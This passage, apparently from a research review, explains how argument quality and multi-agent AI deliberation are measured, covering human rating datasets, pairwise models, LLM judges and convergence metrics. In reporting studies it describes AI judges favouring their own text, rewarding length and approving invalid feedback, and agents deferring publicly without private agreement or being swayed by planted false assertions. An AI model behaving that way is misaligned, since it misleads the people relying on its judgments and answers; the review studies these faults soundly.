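The largest of the early datasets with absolute ratings came from IBM, whose researchers had built Project Debater, a system that debates people. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 arguments of up to 210 characters on 71 topics. Ten annotators judged each argument by answering yes or no to whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech. Gretz and colleagues chose a yes-or-no question because they thought people would use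 a numerical scale in different ways.

They then turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (summed reliability of the annotators who said yes) / (summed reliability of all annotators who answered)

An annotator's reliability is their average kappa with other annotators who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. Suppose three annotators have reliabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and only the third says no. The score is (0.20 + 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75, compared with 0.67 if all three counted equally. Weighting by reliability reduces the influence of careless annotators, but it also reduces the influence of a careful annotator who disagrees with most of the others. On a contested question, that person may simply hold a minority view.

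The average reliability was only 0.12. This reflects disagreement over which arguments were good rather than carelessness or misunderstanding, because in the same task the annotators largely agreed on which side each argument supported, with an average kappa of 0.83.

Pooling the annotators' answers offsets much of the disagreement. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten annotators of each argument into two groups of five, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.42. The standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.59 for the full ten-person score, which is high enough to compare large sets of arguments but too low to judge any one of them with much confidence.

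Three experts also graded 100 of these arguments on ten of the taxonomy's dimensions. The best- and worst-scoring arguments differed most in global relevance and effectiveness, so the IBM score seems to reflect relevance and persuasiveness more than sound logic. Other datasets measure different qualities. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) compares four datasets, and in one of them the top score means only that a reader can interpret the argument easily. Arguments with the same score in different datasets may therefore have little in common.

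### Comparing arguments in pairs

Instead of rating arguments on a scale, annotators can compare two and pick the better one. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) collected both individual and pairwise judgments of the same arguments, and found that they agreed when the individual scores were far apart. Gretz and colleagues ran a similar check on the larger dataset, discarding pairs that split the annotators. When two scores differed by 0.25 or less, annotators preferred the higher-scoring argument in 66 per cent of pairs. When the gap exceeded 0.75, they always preferred it, but fewer than 1 per cent of pairs had a gap that large.

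The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each argument a positive strength, written γ, so that the probability of argument i beating argument j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose 15 people judge three arguments for closing the street by comparing each pair. X is the delivery plan, Y is the claim that less traffic would make the street safer, and Z is the remark that other towns have closed streets.

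| Pair | Result | Strengths | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 10 to 5 | 4 and 2 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67 |
| Y against Z | 10 to 5 | 2 and 1 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 |
| X against Z | 12 to 3 | 4 and 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these results exactly, as would 40, 20 and 10, because only the ratios matter. Real data don't fit exactly, so software searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

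The model doesn't need a comparison of every pair. If nobody had compared X with Z, the other two results would still give strengths of 4, 2 and 1. This saves a lot of work, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of arguments.

However, the strengths are relative, so one of X, Y and Z would still rank first if all three were terrible. Comparing rooms requires annotators to compare arguments from different rooms, since separate rankings share no common scale. The strengths also don't show circular preferences. If X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, each by 10 to 5, all three would get the same strength.

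### Language models as annotators

Early automatic scorers often relied on surface features of the text. According to the error analysis in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), one version of the scorer underrated arguments that made a logical point with bad spelling or grammar, and another overrated arguments full of exclamation marks and capital letters. Large language models can follow written definitions of quality, which should help them avoid such errors.

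Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both long since superseded, to rate the arguments in the corpus of Wachsmuth and colleagues, and gave them the definition of each quality dimension. They ran every prompt at least three times. Three runs of PaLM 2 agreed almost perfectly, with an overall alpha of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.40 for the three human experts. But those runs all came from the same model, and their alpha fell to between 0.76 and 0.78 when the prompt also asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5's ratings also changed with the wording of the prompt. It gave mostly medium ratings with the experts' definitions, and more high ratings with definitions simplified for students.

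To compare the models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only the arguments that all the experts, or all the students, had scored the same, which are probably the easier ones. PaLM 2 did best on appropriateness and global relevance, where alpha reached 0.71. But GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on both local and global sufficiency, and PaLM 2 did so with the students on global sufficiency. This is a problem because these dimensions cover whether a speaker has given enough support and answered the other side.

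The study recommends language models as additional annotators because adding five PaLM 2 ratings to those of the three experts raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. Much of that gain is an artefact, because 10 of the 28 pairs of raters consist of two PaLM 2 runs, which nearly always match. Adding only one PaLM 2 rating to the experts' ratings lowered alpha to 0.37.

Pairwise judgments might suit models better. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments. For each pair, the model picked the better argument or declared a tie, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Ocampo and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human choices. The best model, Llama-70B with three worked examples in its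 prompt, reached a rank correlation of 0.48. It gave the same label as the human annotator for 53 per cent of pairs, whereas always answering "A" would have matched 47 per cent.

The paper also reports a kappa of 0.49, which it calls moderate. This figure is doubtful because the paper gives a kappa of 0.29 for random answers and about 0.43 for always answering "A", and Cohen's kappa should be about zero in both cases. If Llama-70B used each of the three labels about as often as people did, its Cohen's kappa would be near 0.2. The rank correlation is better evidence, since always answering "A" gets only 0.12 on that measure.

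Ocampo and colleagues found no dimension harder than the others, which seems to contradict the earlier failure on sufficiency. It may be easier to say which of two arguments answers more objections than to say whether one of them answers enough. Or the model and the human annotators may both have given their general impression, whatever the question. The data don't show which explanation is right. Only one person judged each pair, so the data also don't show how closely a second person would have agreed with the first.

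*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had two law graduates pick the more persuasive argument in each of 180 pairs of legal arguments written by language models. They agreed on 100 pairs, when random choices would have given about 90. Matching human performance is therefore a low standard when Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, report that language models are on a par with people at telling strong debate arguments from weak ones.

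Rescala and colleagues did better than people by combining several models, but this only helps if the models make different mistakes. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of automated debate, frontier models often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some came from the same family. Their consensus did not reliably match the official labels. The gap was largest on "quality", the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for. This rule is similar to the requirement that an argument's premises be acceptable.

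A model may also rank arguments much as people do but use the rating scale differently. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, asked 23 models to rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5, and compared their ratings with those of 15 people per speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches in a similar order to the human raters but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an old model, about 1.5 on average, almost two points lower than the human raters did. A model's raw scores therefore can't be treated as equivalent to human scores.

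Sternlicht and colleagues selected the best judge from each of five model families, and all five rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. No human raters checked this result. If the ratings reflect a preference for fluent, well-organised prose, model judges will have trouble telling good arguments from bad ones among AI agents, which all write that way.

The arguments an AI model calls convincing can also differ from those that change its answer. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a yes-or-no question with one paragraph supporting each answer, and counted how often the model sided with each paragraph. This win rate had little correlation with whether the model called the paragraph convincing when asked directly. A high rating from a model is therefore poor evidence that an argument persuaded the agents who read it.

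### Counting a speaker's reasons

Cappella, Price and Nir (2002), in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, extended the measurement from one argument to a whole speaker. A person's argument repertoire consists of the relevant reasons they can give for their own opinion and those they think people on the other side might have. Each distinct reason earns one point. The count for the other side is more interesting for deliberation, because people can score on it only if they know why somebody might disagree.

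Cappella and colleagues report that argument repertoire is a reliable measure, and that people with larger repertoires were more likely to attend online discussion groups during the 2000 American presidential campaign. High scorers also tend to be older, better educated and more interested in politics, according to the reference page *Argument repertoire*. It is reassuring that informed people score well, but the page warns that high scorers may just be people who like debates, and verbal skill could produce much the same pattern.

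Researchers can also measure repertoire as an outcome of discussion. *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?* (Price, Cappella and Nir) used a survey of 1,684 Americans to examine whether encountering disagreement in political conversation broadens people's understanding of other perspectives.

The method needs some care with AI agents because a language model can list a dozen reasons on either side of a street closure before any discussion begins. A questionnaire therefore mostly measures what the model learned in training. It makes more sense to count the reasons an agent uses in the transcript, or those it lists only after another agent has raised them. Even then, the count ignores how strong the reasons are, so five weak reasons score higher than one decisive reason.

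### From good arguments to good deliberation

Even if annotators scored every argument in a discussion perfectly, the average score would not indicate whether the agents answered one another. It would stay the same if someone shuffled the turns or swapped half of them for equally strong arguments from another discussion. Wachsmuth and colleagues left deliberation out of their survey on the grounds that it mainly concerns how groups communicate, for instance through participation and respect. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists a dataset that could connect research on argument quality with research on deliberation. It contains 513 speeches from a deliberative poll with participants from several countries, though most collections come from essays, debate portals and crowd workers.

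Behrendt and colleagues list redundant posts and failure to refer to other people's contributions as common faults of online discussions. An average of argument scores penalises neither. If agent 1 makes its delivery argument in all three rounds, the argument scores well each time, and the repetition may raise the room's average.

A persuasive argument may also be unsound. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote an old question about whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that should. Datasets built by asking people what they find convincing measure whether an argument persuades. An agent could invent a figure for accidents on the street, and annotators who couldn't check it might well rate the argument higher for being specific.

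Defenders of argument scores can reply that raters could read the discussion so far and judge what each new turn adds, rather than read each argument in isolation. Repeated arguments and turns that ignored an objection would then score low. Global relevance and global sufficiency in the taxonomy already allow for this. For whole debates, Wachsmuth and colleagues mention "dialectical satisfactoriness", which requires participants to sufficiently answer all questions and objections.

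This would deal with repetition and much of the talking past one another, if raters can apply it. But it depends heavily on global sufficiency, where the human experts agreed least and both older models went wrong. It also would not deal with invented facts. Raters can only check a turn against objections that somebody has raised, so a one-sided case looks complete when opponents don't voice their objections.

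### Scores for Rooms A, B and C

Suppose the arguments in each room average 2.5 out of 3 for cogency. In Room B, only agents 1 and 2 make arguments, while the opponents' six turns contain only compliments and deference. The last row of the table shows how many reasons agent 4 states or acknowledges in the transcript, first for the side it ends up supporting and then for the other.

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Room C |
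|---|---|---|---|
| Average cogency of the arguments | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, counting a turn without an argument as 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Agent 4's repertoire | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 2 |

The plain average does not distinguish between the rooms. Annotators normally set aside texts that contain no argument, as Wachsmuth and colleagues did, and this removes the turns that make Room B bad. Giving those turns the lowest score puts Room B last, but it would also penalize an agent for asking a useful question.

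Room C ranks first on repertoire. There, Agent 4 has its own point about residents who cannot walk far, and it acknowledges both the delivery plan and the aim of a safer street. In Room A, its repertoire includes the delivery objection and the plan that answers it. Neither repertoire nor the DQI requires anyone to change sides.

It is also nearly as easy to fool. In the version of Room B where the opponents defer but add reasons about noise and air, agent 4's repertoire becomes 2 + 0. This total equals Room A's, and only the lack of reasons for the other side reveals the deference. Both added reasons are cogent enough, and a rater who knows the whole discussion would find them new and see that they ignore no open objection.

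## Language models as judges of a discussion

People who read a whole discussion can notice repeated arguments and unanswered objections, but their time is expensive. An LLM judge can read the same transcript cheaply. Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, report that GPT-4 can rate every contribution to a 45-minute discussion for under four dollars. Showing that the ratings are good is harder, particularly when people disagree about what the right rating is.

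### Setting up a judge

Gelauff and colleagues work with a Stanford platform where small groups discuss policy by video. They gave GPT-4 each contribution, along with the topic and everything the group had already said on the same agenda item. The model then rated its agreement with a statement about the contribution from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and explained the rating in one sentence. Separate queries covered justification, novelty, whether the contribution built on earlier ones, and whether it would improve the rest of the discussion.

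The wording of a criterion matters more than its name. The statement used to score justification was that the contribution "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The resident's story about her mother's trips to the doctor could therefore get top marks here, though it would probably earn only a 1 out of 3 for justification under the DQI.

A short invented scoring guide shows how much can depend on one line. The judge reads a whole transcript and awards a point for each statement that is true:

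> 1. Every participant gives at least one reason for their position.
> 2. Participants are courteous and acknowledge one another's contributions.
> 3. By the end, the participants have moved closer to a shared position.

Suppose the researcher replaces line 3 with "Participants who change position name the argument that changed their mind, and the group explains any disagreement that remains."

| Room | Score with the original line 3 | Score with the new line 3 |
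|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

Unexplained deference in Room B and reasoned disagreement in Room C get the same score under the original guide, but their scores differ by two points under the new one. A researcher who asks only for a rating of how "constructive" a discussion was leaves the choice of scoring criteria to the model.

The researcher also has to decide whether the judge rates one turn at a time or the whole transcript. Rating each turn separately shows where a discussion went wrong and avoids the risk that the ending affects the ratings of earlier turns. Rating the whole transcript can catch faults that no single turn contains, such as an objection that nobody answers, but it produces a single number, and the researcher can't tell which turns produced it.

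The judge can choose the better of two transcripts instead of scoring each one. Its strictness then doesn't matter, as long as it treats both transcripts alike, but the comparison doesn't show how good either transcript is.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word, which affects how repeatable its ratings are. Sternlicht and colleagues set it to 0.01, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. This is convenient but hides borderline cases. If a judge at a higher temperature rates the same transcript 2, 4 and 3 on three runs, the researcher learns that the rating is uncertain.

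Evidence that averaging several models improves judgments is mixed. When Sternlicht and colleagues combined three relatively weak judges, agreement with human ratings rose slightly, but combining the strong judges made no difference. Another option is to let judges confer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) tests a strict judge and a lenient one that exchange views and settle on a score, and reports a downward bias. Judges that confer can also conform to each other, which is a fault the panel is supposed to detect in the discussion it judges.

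### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

A consistent judge gives the same transcript the same score every time. Gelauff and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each of 30 contributions five times. The average variance of its ratings was 0.13 for justification and between 0.01 and 0.08 for the other criteria, so repeated ratings typically differed by a fraction of a point.

That kind of stability is poor evidence of accuracy, since a judge that gave every transcript a 4 would be perfectly stable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open-weight models scored 300 answers three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97 and 92 per cent of the answers, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. I would not rely on those exact figures.

 

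The models are far less capable than frontier models. The nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97, which is unusually high for independent ratings on a 100-point scale.

Different judges agree fairly well about simple features of a transcript. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) gave four models the same conversations and asked what position a speaker had taken. All four agreed on 70 per cent of conversations. Any two disagreed on 10 to 22 per cent, depending on the pair, mostly where the speaker's position was ambiguous.

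LLM judges agree less on criteria that require more interpretation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagreed substantially with one another even though each was reasonably self-consistent, and suggests that judges are better suited to clear surface signals than to nuanced ones. The C-DQI results fit this, since models agreed far more about decorum than about justification.

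Judges with similar average accuracy can also differ in severity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of prompt, rating scale and model, all of which were between 92.7 and 98.3 per cent accurate. On one subset of items, however, some judges erred only by passing bad responses and others only by failing good ones. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5 per cent of ambiguous items. A researcher who changes the judge halfway through a study may therefore mistake a difference between judges for a difference between rooms.

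Agreement among judges on a ranking can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), three models scored 20 outputs, four from each of five ways of organising agents. All three scored structured deliberation above unstructured debate, which the paper takes to rule out the bias of a single judge. But on a ten-point scale, the gap was 1.60 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.21 for GPT-4o. With only four outputs per method, a gap of 0.21 could easily be chance. The models also scored the agents' outputs rather than the quality of their deliberation.

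How closely a model judge matches people depends on the statistic used. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that marks everything 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores correlate with theirs at 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Sternlicht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B ranked the speeches less accurately than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but had a higher kappa with human raters, probably because the spread of its scores was closer to theirs. Correlation is enough for ranking rooms, but comparing a room with a fixed standard, or with discussions that people have scored, requires agreement on the scores themselves.

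### When judges agree more than people do

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among model judges, among people, and between the two groups on the same task. GPT-5.4 read the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression and reasoned about whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared its reasoning with the Court's. They rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively it covered each of four legal steps and how concise it was overall, and gave a missing step 0.

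| Criterion | Alpha among the students | Alpha among the models | Correlation of each model with the students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. The comprehensiveness ratings fit that conclusion, but on conciseness the models agreed with one another no better than the students did, because DeepSeek was lenient and Claude was strict.

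The students' low alpha doesn't mean that they rated at random. Their comprehensiveness scores were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time, and most were 4 or 5. Scores this similar keep alpha low, as they do kappa. But this also means that the students did not reliably distinguish a 4 from a 5, which limits how well any judge could correlate with their average. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

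reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If alpha is the reliability of one student, the reliability of three students together is 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that is always right can be expected to correlate with their average at no more than the square root of that, about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of this maximum, and Claude's 0.16 is one third. The estimate is rough because alpha is noisy in so small a study, but the case against the models is weaker than it appears from the raw correlations.

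The models may have agreed with one another because they applied the written criteria more consistently than the students did. Their agreement may also come partly from the steps they marked as missing. When GPT-5.4 had no guidance on legal method, the models marked more steps as missing than the students did (8 per cent against 4 per cent), and a few zeros on which all the models agree can raise alpha a good deal.

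Model judges may agree with one another because they have learned the same habits. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Play Favorites* that models with shared architecture or training data may also share an "evaluation lens". If every model scores polished prose half a point too high, the models will agree, but their average will also be half a point too high.

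### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It requires at least three people to rate a shared sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, but doesn't require correct answers for those items. The test compares the model with each person in turn.

Suppose three people rate a turn 2, 4 and 4, and the model rates it 4. The test first sets aside the person who gave it a 2 and uses the other two ratings as the standard. The model matches both, while the person is two points away, so the model does better on this turn. The test then sets aside one of the people who gave it a 4, which leaves 2 and 4 as the standard. This person and the model gave the same rating, so they tie, and a tie counts in favour of both. (For numerical ratings, closeness is the root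 mean square difference from the remaining ratings. For categories, it is the share of exact matches.)

Repeating this over all the turns gives two proportions for each annotator. The first, F, is the share of turns on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the other, H, is the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. The model wins against the annotator if the data show with statistical significance that

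F > H − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the extra cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose the model is closer on 25 of 100 turns, an expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Counting ties for both, F is 0.70 and H is 0.75. With an allowance of 0.2, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the model wins if the result survives a correction for testing several annotators, even though the expert was closer more often. With an allowance of 0.1, p is about 0.25 and the model doesn't win. The model passes the whole test if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

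A pass therefore means that, taking cost into account, the model is about as useful as one more annotator of the same kind. It justifies using that model, with that prompt, for that criterion and on similar material. It does not carry over to other criteria. When models rated summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency, so a pass for respect would not support using the model to score justification.

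Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, and adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly all the models. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts compared two conversations between a user and a chatbot. This task is the closest of the ten to judging a discussion, but the dataset was also the smallest, with 120 items, so a good judge might have failed for lack of data.

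A model can easily outperform careless annotators, so researchers should report how well the annotators agreed. If they disagree widely, the model will usually fail, because the standard changes depending on who is left out.

One weakness of the test is that a judge can maximise its score by predicting the annotators' average. When most ratings are the same, a judge can score nearly as well by always giving the most common one. On the summaries, Mistral-7B had the best average chance of doing at least as well as an annotator (0.62), although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels and propose a correction. Ratings of discussions among AI agents can need the same correction. For example, Okuhara and Ito's scores for respect were about 9 in every condition.

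### Judging contributions and speeches

To check GPT-4's ratings of human deliberation, Gelauff and colleagues had eight research assistants rate the same 30 contributions, taken from discussions of climate change and voting systems. The assistants often disagreed, and their ratings of the same contribution were typically spread by about a point. The researchers then compared GPT-4 with each assistant, pair and group of three by how close their ratings came to the average of the remaining assistants. GPT-4 came closer than single assistants on all four criteria and closer than pairs on all but justification, but groups of three came closer than GPT-4 on all four.

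This comparison favours judges that avoid extreme ratings. An average of several ratings is seldom extreme, so a judge that always answered 4 might come closer to it than many individual raters do, even if it couldn't tell a good contribution from a bad one. Correlating the judge's ratings with the average ratings across contributions would be a better check, though 30 contributions is a small sample for that too.

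The assistants also rated one another's scores and justifications alongside GPT-4's, without knowing the source of each, and preferred GPT-4's. This is encouraging, but a well-written justification can make a doubtful score look reasonable.

GPT-4 scored contributions 0.64 points lower than the assistants did on justification, and 0.31 points higher on whether a contribution would improve the discussion. A constant difference cancels out when the same judge scores both sides of an experiment. Gelauff and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to test pop-up messages that encourage silent participants to speak. Contributions that followed a message scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher on every criterion than contributions made when the platform had randomly withheld the message.

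A judge's severity is not always constant, however. In the debate-speech benchmark of Sternlicht and colleagues, Qwen-72B scored GPT-2's speeches harshly but gave speeches by people about the same average score as human raters did, so no single correction would work for both. More importantly here, the benchmark contains only opening speeches, so a judge could do well on it without being able to tell whether anybody answered an objection, which is the main difference between Rooms A and B.

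Human raters may disagree because they read a vague scoring guide differently, in which case a clearer guide would help. They may also disagree about what makes a discussion good. One rater may mark Room C down because the agents never agreed, while another marks it up because the agents worked out what divided them. If the raters give it a 1 and a 5, a judge that returns the average of 3 reflects neither rater's view. A better approach is to write a separate guide for each view and check the judge on each guide against people who accept it.

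Researchers can also test a judge by editing a transcript in a way that should clearly change the score. If they delete the reasons from Room A's transcript and leave the compliments, any judge of reasoning should give it a lower score. This test doesn't require agreement on what the original score should have been.

### Known biases

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including length, order and sycophancy, and found severe biases in most judges, even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that biases have more influence when the texts differ little in quality. This probably applies to discussions among AI agents, because the agents all write fluently. Some measures of belief change use a judge's ratings as weights, so the judge's biases affect those measures too.

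A model may prefer its own writing, but a high score for its own text is not proof of this, because the text may really be better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the two by comparing judges with human raters on 5,364 texts from nine models. Leaving out some adjustments, their equation is:

judge's rating = a + b × human rating + c (if the judge wrote the text) + d (if a related model wrote it)

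Suppose a is zero, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. The judge then gives a text that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts and those of related models, but Llama 3 8B marked its own texts down.

The same problem can distort comparisons between deliberation methods. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of AI agents that deliberate on behalf of people, found that a GPT judge's preferences changed considerably depending on whether GPT or Gemini had written each side's statement. The researchers then had one model write all the statements and two unrelated models judge them.

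Length can influence a judge even if the extra words add nothing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) padded answers with repetitive lists. Two of the three judges tested preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and the third, GPT-4, did so 9 per cent of the time. These models are old, but the check is still useful. If adding a round in which the agents restate their positions raises a discussion's score, the judge is rewarding length.

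The same study found that most judges favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders. *Habermolt* counts a verdict only if it is the same both times, which removes the most obvious effect of order but also discards many verdicts on closely matched answers.

Fluency is harder to remove. The GPT-4.1 speeches that judges preferred to those of expert debaters had clear paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, so they were untidy, as spoken language often is. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may explain some of the preference. Rewriting both sets in the same style before judging, without changing the arguments, would show how much of the preference is due to style.

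An agreeable judge can approve too readily. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They correctly identified more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. If half of the feedback were valid, such a judge would approve more than 85 per cent of all the feedback. By contrast, the strong judges of debate speeches were stricter than people, so a judge that is lenient on one task may be harsh on another.

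Judges may favour discussions in which the participants agree with one another, though the evidence is indirect. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, lists a bias towards cheerful or neutral text over negative text, and another towards majority opinions. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimates how much many attributes of a text matter in models' judgments, and finds that respectfulness (0.95) and politeness (0.82) matter more than quality of justification (0.58). But these results don't come from comparing transcripts with equally good reasoning.

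No published study seems to have tested directly whether judges score a harmonious discussion above an equally reasoned disagreement. A researcher could easily test this by writing a second ending for Room C in which agents 3 and 4 accept closure, keeping the earlier arguments and the length the same. A judge of reasoning should not score the second version higher unless the new ending gives a better reason. Varying the tone separately would show whether the judge is responding to agreement or to politeness.

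### Rooms A and B from the transcript alone

A competent judge with a suitable guide should be able to rank Room A above Room B. In Room A, the judge can trace the delivery objection to the plan that answered it, and then to the turns in which agents 3 and 4 changed sides. In Room B, the opponents never explain their objection, and they change position after hearing only arguments they had already rejected.

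However, the judge cannot establish what caused the changes. Agents 3 and 4 in Room A might have given in to the majority anyway and mentioned the delivery plan because it sounded like a respectable reason, and the transcript would be the same.

A language model judge may also miss dissent that the agents do not express openly. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a judge on feedback about performances such as recitals. The judge saw only the words, while the human annotators knew what each speaker privately thought. The judge identified all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 veiled criticisms. "It was interesting" is a criticism if the speaker privately gave the performance 0 out of 3, but nobody could be sure of that from the remark alone.

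In Room B, agent 4 praises the other side's thoughtful contributions and privately moves from -2 to 1. It could have used the same words and stayed at -2. Giving the judge the private stances would reveal that difference, but not why an agent moved. To find out why, a researcher would have to rerun the discussion without the delivery plan and see whether the opponents still changed sides.

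## Measures of convergence and belief change

A researcher can record each agent's answer in every round and measure how the answers change, instead of having a judge read the transcript. This requires few resources, and anyone who applies the same formula to the same record gets the same number. The difficulty is validity, since persuasion and deference can produce the same stances.

### Spread, entropy, flips and probabilities

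If stances are numbers, the usual measure of convergence is the fall in their standard deviation. For A agents whose stances in round t are x₁ to x_A, with an average of x̄, the spread is

σₜ = √( [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (x_A − x̄)²] / A )

Multiple-choice answers have no order, so the distance between options B and D means nothing. Researchers can use entropy there instead:

Hₜ = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of agents that give answer k. Entropy is 0 when all agents give the same answer. With four agents, its maximum is 2, when each gives a different answer.

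| Rooms A and B | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stances | 2, 1, -1, -2 | 2, 1, 0, -1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Spread | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| Entropy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.81 |

In round 2, both opponents move one step towards the others, and the spread falls. Entropy stays at 2 because all four agents still report different numbers, and it falls only in round 3. In Room C, neither measure changes in any round.

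The flip rate is the share of agents that change their answer or side. It is 0.5 in Rooms A and B, since two of the four agents change sides between the first round and the last. Comparing only those two rounds misses an agent that switches and later switches back, while counting round by round records two flips.

An agent can also lose most of its confidence without changing its answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, therefore had agents state a probability for every option in every round. If an agent lowers its probability for option B from 0.95 to 0.55, it may still answer B, but the change of -0.40 shows that it has become less confident. The group's pooled probability for an option is the average of the agents' probabilities. Wang and colleagues treat the stated numbers as noisy proxies for belief, partly because the wording of the prompt can affect them.

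With an open-weight model, researchers can read the probabilities from the model itself. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, do this for an agent whose previous answer was X and whose peer answered Y:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Suppose the model gives X a probability of 0.6 and Y a probability of 0.2, so m is -1.10. After the agent reads its peer's message, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, and m is 0.51. The rise of 1.61 measures how far the message moved the agent towards Y, but it doesn't show whether an argument caused the shift.

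### Public and private answers

An agent may give a group a different answer from the one it gives alone. Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, where a person goes along with a group, from private acceptance. *Silent Dissent* (2026) points out that a count of converted agents includes both those that were persuaded and those that only went along.

In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents from nine models first made private decisions. They then saw ambiguous public comments from their peers, announced a public decision and guessed what the others privately thought. Agents often formed false beliefs about their peers, and groups converged publicly on outcomes that their members had not privately supported. But the private decisions came before the comments, so part of the difference between private and public decisions could reflect real changes of mind. Asking for another private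 decision afterwards would help to distinguish these changes from public agreement that agents didn't privately share.

Public statements can understate belief change as well as overstate it. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) planted agents that repeatedly asserted a false answer in discussions of factual questions. After every round, they asked the other agents for their own answers in a separate call that the group could not see. With three planted agents among ten, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6 per cent of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 per cent. These rates don't carry over to ordinary discussions.

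An agent's private answer depends on what it can see when it answers. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) elicits beliefs before the discussion, in a separate context with no group history. This method would not work after a discussion, because the agent would not know what the others had said. Huang and colleagues therefore include the last five rounds in the prompt.

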